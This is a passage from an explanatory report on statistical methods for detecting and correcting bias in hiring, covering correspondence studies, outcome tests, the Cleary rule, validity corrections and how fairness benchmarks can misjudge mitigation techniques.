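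Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that software can learn to penalize words associated with women even from unbiased hiring decisions. This can happen if its data leave out something relevant to the job that is correlated with gender, because the words then stand in for the missing information. Amazon's abandoned screening tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", but this doesn't prove that the company's earlier hiring was biased, as people usually assume.

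Isley and colleagues found an example in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They trained software on numerical summaries of the application documents to predict the scores that admissions officers had given, treating those scores as correct. When they changed the gender cues in an application, the software rated the female version about 0.64 points higher on a 4-to-20 scale, with a margin of error of 0.56. Models that used broader information, including the records of past students, showed almost no such bias. Isley and colleagues take this to suggest that the officers weren't biased and that the software had used gender to make up for information it lacked. Someone who saw only the software's preference could easily have blamed the officers.

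Collecting more labels from the same source can make the problem worse. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compared five methods of choosing which examples people should label next, and measured the gap in accuracy between text in African American English and other text. Uncertainty sampling, a common method, was the fairest of the five when judged by the collected labels but the least fair when judged by a more trustworthy set. Most employers don't have a more trustworthy set of labels to check against.

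### Estimating the bias factor from past hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan offer a formula for the bias factor β that uses only a history of hires. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, they consider a committee that makes one hire a year, each time from a pool with α minority applicants for every majority applicant. If N of its m hires are from the minority, the value of β that makes this history most probable is

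β = [(m/N − 1) × α]^(1/(1+δ))

where δ describes the power law that ability follows, as before. Dividing a group's abilities by β makes it rarer, by a factor of β^(1+δ), for anyone in the group to score above a given high bar. The group then competes for the top place as if it were smaller. With δ = 1 and β = 2, 100 minority applicants produce as many very high scores as 25 majority applicants would. Against 100 majority applicants, they win 25 places in every 125, or 20%. Working backwards, a firm with equal pools and 20 minority hires out of 100 gets an estimate of β = 2.

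The formula gives β = 1, meaning no bias, whenever a group's share of hires is what random selection would produce. That would be 50 hires out of 100 with equal pools, or 20 out of 100 if the minority makes up a fifth of all applicants. This is the right answer if the groups are equally able, which Kleinberg and Raghavan openly assume. Otherwise the formula measures bias and ability together:

- If minority applicants are half as able as majority applicants and the committee is unbiased, the minority again wins 20 of 100 places from equal pools. The formula gives β = 2, although there is no bias.
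- If minority applicants are twice as able and the committee halves their scores, they win 50 of 100. The formula gives β = 1, although β is really 2.

A longer hiring history makes the estimate of β more precise, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from bias or ability. With 20 minority hires out of 100, sampling error alone allows a β between about 1.6 and 2.6. With 2,000 out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 1.95 and 2.05. The formula would give an equally precise estimate if the whole difference were in ability, though an employer could easily mistake that precision for proof of bias.

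The estimate of β also depends on δ, which a list of hires doesn't show. The same 20 hires out of 100 give β = 2.5 if δ is 0.5 and β = 1.4 if δ is 3.

Other corrections depend on similar assumptions. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes a way to train fair software on biased labels without changing the labels. The method assumes that unbiased, true labels exist and that the recorded ones were produced by a possibly biased person who was otherwise trying to be accurate.

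### Two opposed starting assumptions

Because hiring data cannot show which assumption is true, anyone who corrects scores, or decides not to, is taking a position on which one is. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named two common positions on how the qualities an employer would like to judge, such as knowledge of the job, relate to the features it can observe, such as years of experience.

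- *We're all equal*: the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter.
- *What you see is what you get*: the observed features reflect those qualities with very little distortion.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates both assumptions without the qualifiers "nearly" and "very little". In that exact form, World 1 satisfies "we're all equal" and World 2 satisfies "what you see is what you get". A world with an ability gap of 0.2 and a markdown of 0.3 satisfies neither, so rejecting one assumption does not establish the other.

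The factual case for assuming equality rests on evidence that a measure works differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that the verbal questions of the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American students.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this view, the groups may differ by the time people apply, but the differences come from things outside their control, such as the quality of their local school, and should not count against them. Better measurement could refute the factual claim that the groups do not differ, but not the moral one, so two people who both say "we're all equal" may disagree about what evidence would change their minds.

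A weakness of the factual claim is that it has to hold for applicants, who are not a random sample of the population. If members of one group apply only when they are very sure they qualify, that group's applicants will be stronger on average, even if the two populations are equally able.

The case for taking scores at face value is that it lets an employer treat people with similar records alike and hold them responsible for their own effort. Random noise is a minor objection because ordinary statistical methods can handle it. The assumption that scores can be taken at face value is most plausible when the measure is close to the work, such as a typing test for a typist, and much less plausible when the score is somebody's impression of a candidate's potential.

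Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. Friedler and colleagues prove that if observed features are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar features similarly is also fair in terms of their true qualities. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them equal outcomes is non-discriminatory, but if they aren't, the same rule discriminates against the group that would do the job better. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, sorts ranking methods by whether they aim at equal outcomes or equal treatment.

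Friedler and colleagues argue that the choice of assumption depends on the task and on the moment at which the playing field should be level, an idea they take from Roemer. In their example, a college might judge applicants on what they have achieved by the time they apply or on the potential they were born with. By the same reasoning, an employer filling a skilled post next month has more reason to take demonstrated skill at face value than one choosing trainees for a ten-year career.

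### Distaste, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs

Even an employer that knows its evaluators treat group B worse may not be able to tell why. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes the two sources of discrimination that economists traditionally recognise. In taste-based discrimination, the employer values equally productive people differently because of their identity. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but uses group membership to estimate it. Most models of statistical discrimination assume that the employer's beliefs about the groups are correct, but newer work allows them to be mistaken.

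*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) shows that distaste, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs can all produce the same behaviour. In an example based on their model, an employer estimates an applicant's productivity as 0.8 times their test score plus 0.2 times what the employer believes is their group's average. It hires anyone whose estimated productivity is at least 6. Group A's average is 5, so an A applicant needs a score of 6.25. Each of the following employers requires a score of 6.75 from a B applicant.

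| Reason | B's true average | What the employer believes it is | Estimate that B applicants must reach | Score that B applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Accurate belief | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Mistaken belief | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |

Scores and decisions alone cannot distinguish these employers, however many are recorded. Researchers who also learn that B's true average is 5 can rule out an accurate belief as the explanation. If they then assume that employers' beliefs are correct, they will attribute the decisions to distaste, though a mistaken belief explains them just as well. Correct information might change a mistaken employer's mind, but probably not the mind of one who dislikes the group, so the remedies differ.

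In the working-paper version of their study, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Nearly half of the papers tried to separate distaste for a group from beliefs about it, but only 7 (6.7%) tested whether those beliefs were accurate.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ran a hiring experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People in the United States and India first answered 50 maths questions. Then 577 other participants, acting as employers, each saw 20 of these workers' profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay for each. The profiles gave gender, age and country, along with irrelevant details such as a favourite colour. An employer who made a hire earned one cent for each question the worker answered correctly, so wages in cents and correct answers are on the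 same scale. Afterwards, the employers estimated each group's average number of correct answers.

| Gap between groups | Wage offered (cents) | Actual correct answers | Correct answers employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers minus American workers | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Indian workers more, although the Americans had done slightly better. A researcher using the usual method, which compares wages with actual performance, would conclude that the employers were prejudiced against Americans. But the employers had expected the Indian workers to do better by 2.72 answers, which is more than enough to explain the wage gap. For gender, the researcher would conclude that the employers were prejudiced against men, because the wage gap was much smaller than the performance gap. Much of the difference between those two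 gaps disappears when the employers' own estimates replace the true scores.

The employers then learned the true averages and made offers to 10 more workers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, or 1.07 cents. The gap between men and women widened by about 0.64 cents, because employers had underestimated the difference in performance. Accurate information can therefore either reduce or increase a disparity.

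The experiment used small stakes in an artificial market, and some of the wage differences were tiny. Employers offered tea drinkers 0.52 cents more than coffee drinkers, nearly the same as the age gap of 0.54 cents, which is a reason not to read much into either. The researchers didn't ask employers about their beliefs again after giving them the information, so they inferred from the new offers that beliefs had changed.

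They propose three ways to find the source of discrimination. The experiment uses two of them: asking evaluators what they believe, and correcting those beliefs to see whether behaviour changes. The third is to vary how much evaluators know about each candidate. If the employers in the earlier example see five test scores instead of one, they rely less on the group average. The extra score that B applicants need falls from 0.50 to 0.10 when the cause is a belief about the group, but only to 0.42 when it is distaste. The additional scores must come from the same kind of test, since an employer might think that a different kind of evidence, such as a degree, is more informative for one group. This method cannot establish whether a belief is accurate, because that requires a reliable measure of productivity.

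### Data of a different kind

To tell World 1 from World 2, a firm needs a measure of ability that the suspected bias doesn't affect; more scores would not help, even two million of them. Suppose the firm can count each employee's output, and the count is an unbiased measure of ability with random error of standard deviation 1. It compares A and B hires who had equal scores. In World 1, the B hires should be better by 0.5 on average, and in World 2 there should be no difference. With about 63 hires from each group, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting the World 1 difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

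This comparison is simple only because the scores in the example contain no noise. Arbuzov shows that when scores are noisy and the groups' average abilities differ, a difference in performance at the cut-off is not enough to identify bias. For example, suppose that half of the variation in scores within each group is noise, that group B is less able by 0.4 on average, and that evaluators also mark it down by 0.4. Among hires with equal scores, the markdown raises the average ability of B hires by 0.2 relative to A hires, and group B's lower average ability reduces it by 0.2. The firm would find no difference in performance and might conclude that its evaluators were fair.

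Bias can also affect output itself. Bohren and colleagues cite research finding that biased treatment on the job had distorted the measured productivity of grocery workers. In another of their examples, baseball pitchers from minority groups expected umpires to be biased and changed how they played, which made their records look worse. In these cases, even a perfect count of output would understate what people could have done if treated fairly.

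Some useful data come only from experiments. Researchers can send employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent group, or an employer can hire some of the people its ranking would reject and measure how they perform.

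## How much do tests for discrimination reveal?

Economists and psychologists have tested hiring for discrimination for decades, mostly with three methods. Correspondence studies send employers made-up applications and count the replies. Outcome tests compare how well the people hired from each group perform. Test validation, which is routine in personnel psychology, checks whether a score predicts job performance equally well for each group. None of these methods measures true ability, so researchers using any of them need assumptions to draw conclusions about bias from the data.

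### Identical applications with different names

In a correspondence study, researchers write applications for fictional people and randomly assign each one a name or other detail that signals a group. Qualifications are the same on average across groups, so a difference in replies must come from the signal.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and one résumé in each pair had a name common among African Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience.

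The gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants appeared only when responses from many employers were combined. In 88% of cases the employer treated both groups alike, usually by calling nobody. About 8.4% of employers favoured white applicants and 3.5% favoured Black applicants, so one employer's response to four résumés is weak evidence about that employer.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied to the same companies repeatedly, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, usually eight to a job. Within 30 days, the firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9%.

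The racial gap in contact rates varied widely between firms, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag at most about one of them. Men and women had equal contact rates on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero can hide discrimination in both directions. The researchers later graded 97 of the companies by name, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that the racial gap reached roughly 24% at the worst.

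The gap also depends on the job. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36,880 applications sent from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs and 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. Some applications listed a sales internship, or programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs where employers can rely on checkable criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, enough to close it. In jobs that depend more on judgement, they did not narrow the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the credentials but could not randomly assign the jobs, which also differ in other ways.

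Braun and colleagues' explanation assumes that all groups are equally productive and that employers' subjective judgements of minority applicants are noisier. Employers discount these noisy assessments, so minority applicants get fewer callbacks. Emelianov and colleagues start from much the same premise but reach the opposite result, because their employer doesn't adjust scores for noise and so selects too many people from the noisier group. The observed gaps fit Braun and colleagues' explanation, but they also fit employers simply marking down minority applicants.

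The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) pooled 2,928 results from correspondence studies of hiring and rental housing around the world between 2000 and 2024. The racial and ethnic gap in positive replies was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that even a perfectly run study could find discrimination where there was none, or miss it where it existed. Neumark (2012) explains why and proposes a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

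A résumé shows only some of what an employer cares about. Suppose an employer calls applicants back if their qualities, both on and off the résumé, add up to more than a bar. It believes that the unseen qualities have the same average in groups A and B but vary more in group A, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.8. If researchers test the employer with résumés that fall 1.5 below the bar, only exceptional unseen qualities would make up the difference, and these are more common in group A. The callback rates are 6.7% for group A and 3.0% for group B, although the employer values the two groups equally.

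Stronger résumés reverse the result. If the résumés are 1 above the bar, an applicant fails only if their unseen qualities are unusually poor, which is also more common in group A. The rates become 84.1% for A and 89.4% for B, so the study seems to show discrimination against A. Researchers rarely know whether their résumés are strong or weak compared with the real applicant pool, so they cannot tell the direction of the error.

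Neumark's correction uses résumés of differing quality. In the table below, the stronger résumé is 0.5 better than the weaker one but still 1 below the bar. The last column describes an employer who thinks unseen qualities vary equally in both groups but marks everyone in group B down by 0.375.

| Résumé | Group A | Group B, if its unseen qualities vary less | Group B, if the employer marks it down |
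|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 6.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Stronger | 15.9% | 10.6% | 8.5% |

We need the stronger résumés as well as the weaker ones to tell the two explanations apart, because the same improvement in a résumé raises callbacks more in a group whose unseen qualities vary less.

This correction works only if an improvement is worth the same to the employer whichever group the applicant belongs to. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. On Neumark's assumption, the weaker response means that Black applicants' unseen qualities vary more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest instead that employers pay less attention to Black applicants' credentials or discount them more heavily, in which case the assumption is false. It can be partly tested, because if only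 the variation differs, the effect of every qualification should shrink by the same proportion. The data did not reject this, though the test could miss a moderate violation.

Neumark also assumes that unseen qualities follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the part of the gap due to employers undervaluing Black applicants grows from 3 points to between 5.4 and 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 4 points.

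In other studies the correction shrinks the estimate. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies of discrimination against minorities that had varied applicants' quality. The estimates in the four housing studies were robust to it. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

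| Study of hiring | Usual estimate of the gap (points) | Corrected estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (not significant) |
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (not significant) |
| Malay applicants compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 |

The Canadian estimate hardly changed. It lost statistical significance because the corrected method is much less precise, so this loss is not evidence that employers treated Pakistani applicants fairly. In the Belgian and Malaysian studies, the conclusion changed because of an assumption that most studies lack the data to test.

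Whether to apply the correction depends on what the study is meant to measure. Neumark argues that a gap caused by unequal variation arises because the résumés sent fall within a narrow range of quality, and that it would not carry over to the real applicant pool. Kline and colleagues measure any difference in treatment, whatever the motive. By that standard, an employer who calls back fewer Black applicants because of a belief about how much applicants vary has still treated equal applications unequally.

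### From callbacks to scores

Even if this dispute were settled, a callback gap would not measure how wrong real candidates' scores are. Converting the gap into a markdown requires knowing how widely employers' assessments of similar résumés vary. If those assessments follow a normal distribution, the gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study corresponds to a markdown of 0.22 standard deviations, and the gap in Kline and colleagues' study to 0.07. If they follow Kleinberg and Raghavan's power law with δ = 1, the bias factors are 1.22 and 1.04. With δ = 3, the factor for Bertrand and Mullainathan's study falls to 1.11. The callback data don't show which conversion is right, and each one describes how employers react to nearly identical strangers, not how much scores vary in a real applicant pool.

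Bias can also enter through the parts of an application that researchers hold equal. The employer who uses past salary as a proxy would pass a correspondence study, because the fictitious man and woman would have the same salary, but real women would still get lower scores. Researchers now run name-swap tests on language models that screen résumés. These tests, which *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces back to correspondence studies, also miss this kind of bias.

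The method also covers only part of hiring. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* notes that it measures discrimination only at the first stage and misses firms that don't use formal search methods, such as those that recruit through friends of their staff. Kline and colleagues add that an employer who treats these applicants equally may still discriminate in interviews or among applicants who are better or worse qualified. They also found that the gap varied little across the outside companies that supply the firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening software was not the main reason some firms discriminated more than others.

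### Comparing how hires perform

An outcome test, based on reasoning proposed by the economist Gary Becker, compares how well the people an employer hired from different groups do on the job. If the employer holds group B to a higher standard than group A, the B applicants it hires should do better than the A applicants it hires. If they do worse, the employer seems to be favouring B.

The test can mislead because it compares the average success rates of the people hired, while the employer's standard sets only the lowest chance of success it will accept. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of success, whatever their group. Among group A's 100 applicants, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 55% chance. Among group B's 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 55% chance. The employer hires all 200. The expected success rates are 72.5% for A and 62% for B, so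 the test would wrongly suggest that the employer favoured B. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people well above the minimum.

The same flaw can hide real discrimination. Suppose group B instead has 50 people with an 80% chance of success, 50 with 65% and 50 with 55%, and the employer requires 60% from B but only 50% from A. It hires the first two sets from group B, who succeed 72.5% of the time, the same rate as the hires from A. The test finds no discrimination, although the employer has turned down 50 people from B who were as likely to succeed as 50 it hired from A.

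#### Looking at the marginal hire

Newer tests try to measure outcomes for people close to the bar. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used the fact that courts in Miami and Philadelphia assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges release more defendants than others. The extra people a lenient judge releases are close to the bar. By comparing how often such Black and white defendants committed misconduct before trial, they concluded that judges were biased against Black defendants.

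The same approach would work in the first hiring example if two recruiters reviewed identical pools, with a strict one requiring a 70% chance of success and a lenient one requiring 50%. The strict recruiter hires 50 people from group A, of whom 45 succeed, and 20 from group B, of whom 18 succeed. The lenient recruiter hires everyone, and gets 72.5 successes from A and 62 from B. The 50 extra hires from A add 27.5 successes and the 80 extra from B add 44. The success rate among the extra hires is 55% in both groups, so the apparent favouritism disappears.

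This test requires that applications be assigned to recruiters at random and that the lenient recruiter accept everyone the strict one would. It fails if the two recruiters differ in what they look for as well as in how demanding they are. Many employers also have too few hires near the cutoff for precise estimates.

Equal results at the margin do not rule out every kind of discrimination, either. The three employers described earlier all required the same higher score from B applicants, but for different reasons. The weakest A hire has an expected productivity of 6. The weakest B hire has 6.4 if the employer dislikes the group or wrongly thinks it less productive on average, but 6 if the employer is right that it is less productive on average. Comparing the weakest hires would therefore detect distaste and mistaken beliefs, without distinguishing between them, but would miss discrimination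 based on accurate beliefs.

#### Adding the selection rate

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used both the rate at which police searched drivers and the rate at which those searches found something to estimate how suspicious each group's drivers looked and what standard officers applied to them. Using data from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results. Their method assumes a mathematical shape for the distribution of risk, and this assumption can be only partly checked against the data.

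In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) compare both selection rates and success rates between groups. They prove that if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily from the least to the most promising, at least one of the two comparisons must point the right way. Under that condition, when the comparisons agree, both are correct.

Their test would help an employer with accurate performance records tell World 1 from World 2. Group B has a lower selection rate in both worlds. In World 1, where evaluators mark B down, B hires perform better than A hires, so selection rates and performance both correctly point to bias against B. In World 2, where the scores are exact, B hires perform slightly worse, so the two comparisons disagree and the employer should draw no conclusion. If the supervisors who rate performance share the evaluators'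 bias, though, the two worlds look alike again.

### Checking whether a score predicts performance

Personnel psychologists usually examine the score itself. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse performance for its members than they go on to achieve. To check this, researchers fit a line that predicts performance ratings from test scores and see whether one group's ratings fall above or below it. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, psychologists say it shows no differential prediction.

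The rule assumes the ratings are correct. The next table shows what happens when they aren't. In it, the test and the ratings use the same 100-point scale, and neither contains noise.

| Points the test takes off group B | Points supervisors take off group B | B's rating minus A's at equal test scores | What the Cleary rule implies | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Test is fair | Yes |
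| 5 | 0 | +5 | Test is biased against B | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Test is fair | No |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | Test is biased in favour of B | No |

The rule detects only the difference between the two markdowns. An employer who replaced the accurate test in the last row with one that took 5 points off group B would appear to have fixed the problem.

Supervisors may well share the test's bias. Fabris and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. They add that groups with few members in management may get lower ratings when personal relationships with managers influence evaluations. Noise in the test causes a separate problem, as in Arbuzov's example, where a markdown and a difference in average ability cancelled out.

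### Correcting for people nobody hired

Psychologists summarise how well a test works by its validity, the correlation between test scores and performance. They can measure it only among employees, and a correlation shrinks when everyone with a low score is missing. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and the employer uses it to hire 14.2% of group A and 5.8% of group B, as in World 2. The correlation will be about 0.24 among hires from group A and 0.21 among hires from group B, because the employer hired a smaller share of group B. The test would look less accurate for group B even though it works equally well for both.

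Such gaps appear in real data. Berry, Clark and McClure (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests*, found an average correlation between test scores and performance of 0.33 in white samples and 0.24 in Black samples. The test might be noisier for Black candidates, as in the model of Emelianov and colleagues, but the performance ratings might be worse instead, or the Black samples might have had a narrower range of scores.

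Researchers therefore correct the raw correlation for two things, the noise in the ratings and the missing applicants. They correct for noise by dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability, meaning the correlation between two raters judging the same worker. To correct a correlation r for the missing applicants, they calculate

U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among employees.

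Neither quantity is easy to know. A raw correlation of 0.25 rises to 0.31 if the reliability is 0.65, the estimate from the 2024 meta-analysis of supervisors' ratings, and to 0.35 if it is 0.52, a value that many earlier studies used. If applicants' scores are also 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, 0.35 becomes 0.48. Depending on these assumptions, the same data can support a claim that the test is moderately useful or a claim that it is about 50% stronger.

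Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had for decades over-corrected validity estimates for the narrowed range of test scores in their samples. Most validation studies test people who already work for the firm and were hired by some other route, so few low scorers may be missing. Earlier reviews had estimated the narrowing from the minority of studies in which employers hired on the test, then applied that estimate to all the others. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one.

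| Selection method | Validity in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review | Validity according to Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

For an employer hiring the top 10% of applicants by a cognitive test, the change lowers the expected performance of the hires from about 0.90 to 0.54 standard deviations above the average applicant. Cognitive tests and structured interviews were equally good predictors on the older figures, but the interview is clearly better on the newer ones. The interview also has a much smaller average gap between Black and white candidates, about 0.2 standard deviations against 0.8 for the test. An employer might therefore drop the test to improve both quality and representation, largely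 because researchers changed an assumption about people nobody observed.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that current employees can also have a narrow range of scores because earlier hiring has already sorted them, so making no correction amounts to assuming that this narrowing is small. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) pooled 113 studies of cognitive tests from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimated an even lower validity of 0.22.

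A corrected validity does not, on its own, show whether a test is biased. A test could predict performance well within each group and still score everyone in one group 5 points too low.

### What each method identifies

| Method | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence study | Whether employers respond differently to equal applications from different groups | Employers notice the signal and read it as intended |
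| Correspondence study with Neumark's correction | How far employers undervalue a group when deciding on callbacks | A qualification is worth the same to the employer whoever holds it; unseen qualities follow a normal distribution |
| Average outcome test | Which group's hires do better; bias only if the assumptions hold | Applicants above the bar are equally promising in both groups; outcome records are unbiased |
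| Outcome test on marginal hires | Whether the weakest hires from each group do equally well | Applications reach recruiters at random; recruiters differ only in strictness; outcome records are unbiased |
| Selection and success rates combined | Which group faces the higher bar, when both comparisons agree | One group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with promise; outcome records are unbiased |
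| Cleary rule | Whether a score and a performance rating treat the groups consistently | Ratings are unbiased; noise in the scores does not distort the comparison |
| Corrected validity | How strongly a score would predict performance among all applicants | The reliability of the ratings and the spread of scores among applicants are known |

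## Why can a benchmark misjudge a mitigation technique?

Researchers usually compare mitigation techniques on a benchmark, a dataset that gives each person's characteristics and a label, which is recorded as the right answer. They train a model on part of the data, apply a technique, and count how many of the remaining labels the model predicts correctly. This method fails when the labels are biased, just as the Cleary rule fails when supervisors' ratings share the test's bias. If the labels are past hiring decisions, a technique scores well by reproducing whatever bias the recruiters had.

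### Scoring a model that is right about everyone

Suppose a benchmark contains 50 people from group A and 50 from group B, and 20 people in each group are truly qualified. The screeners who supplied the labels recorded eight of the qualified people in group B as unqualified and judged everyone else correctly. The table compares four models that all select the same 20 qualified people from group A.

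| Whom the model selects from group B | Accuracy on the benchmark | True accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 people labelled qualified | 100% | 92% | 0.6 |
| Those 12 and four of the overlooked people | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |
| All 20 qualified people | 92% | 100% | 1 |
| The 12 labelled qualified and eight unqualified people | 92% | 84% | 1 |

A researcher can see only the benchmark accuracy and the impact ratio. Over the first three rows, true accuracy rises from 92% to 100% as the selection rates become equal, but benchmark accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, so fairness appears to reduce accuracy. The benchmark also gives identical results for the last two models, although one selects the qualified people who were overlooked and the other selects people who can't do the job instead.

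Using the labels to measure fairness makes the misjudgement worse. A common standard, equalised odds, requires a model to select the same share of qualified people from each group and the same share of unqualified people. The model that copies the labels meets this standard. The model that is right about everyone appears to violate it in group B's favour, because it selects 8 of the 38 people in group B labelled unqualified and none of the 30 in group A.

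Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that ideal data distributions always exist on which a model can be as fair and as accurate as possible at once. The same model can show a trade-off on a biased dataset and none on the ideal one. But the proof does not establish that an employer's real applicants follow such a distribution.

According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is inevitable in theory when the most accurate model makes different errors across groups and nothing can improve its accuracy for the worst-off group. Equality then requires worse predictions for everyone else. In practice, researchers have sometimes improved both by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

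Most published comparisons of mitigation techniques can't separate real trade-offs from apparent ones, because they test models on data with the same kind of bias as the training data. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) lists nine earlier comparisons, seven of which did this.

### Injecting a known bias

To avoid testing against biased labels, researchers can start with data they are willing to treat as unbiased. They split the data in two and corrupt the training part, for example by changing some of group B's labels from good to bad. They train a model on the corrupted part, with and without the mitigation technique, and test both versions on the untouched part. Because they know what they changed, they can measure how much of the damage the technique undid.

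Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used simulated data modelled on COMPAS, a set of records about defendants in a Florida county. They trained a series of models that enforced equal selection rates with varying strictness, then measured each model's accuracy against both biased and unbiased labels. The fairer models were less accurate against the biased labels but more accurate against the unbiased ones.

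Wick and colleagues generated their data by assuming that the true labels were unrelated to group membership, the "we're all equal" position. They concede that this can look like assuming the conclusion, but point out that fairness alone would not guarantee accuracy, since a model that guesses at random is also fair. They also say their findings don't apply where the assumption is false.

#### Testing a theorem with limited data

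Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can recover the best model from damaged records, assuming unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data the recovery needs in practice. They simulated people with three characteristics, put 20% of them in a minority group, and gave both groups about the same share of good labels. They then flipped 40% of all labels at random and deleted some of the minority's positive examples from the training data. They trained a simple model on this data under an equalised odds constraint and measured how often it agreed with the best possible model.

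| Training examples | Average agreement with the best possible model | Comparison with a model trained without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often worse when few or a moderate number of examples were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or fewer of the minority's positive examples were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level of bias |

With 300 training examples and 90% of the minority's positive examples missing, the constrained model agreed with the best model on only about 64% of minority cases. Akpinar and colleagues point out that many real applications have small datasets and mild or moderate bias, the conditions where the constraint helped least. However, their labels were very noisy, and an employer with cleaner records would presumably need fewer training examples.

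They then broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples each time.

- *Groups with different shares of qualified people.* When the share was 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the constrained model agreed with the best one on only 42.3% of minority cases, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- *Labels noisier in one group.* Agreement in the minority fell as the difference in noise grew.
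- *Minority examples missing at random, whatever their label.* Agreement in the minority stayed above 90% when smaller numbers were missing, but fell to 69.4% when 99% were.
- *One characteristic missing from some minority records.* Agreement mostly stayed above 95%, but fell to 63.5% when it was missing from all of them.

With 40% of labels flipped, the best possible model selects 86% of positively labeled people in the majority but only 60% of those in the minority. A constraint that requires these shares to be equal therefore rules out the best model, however much data is available.

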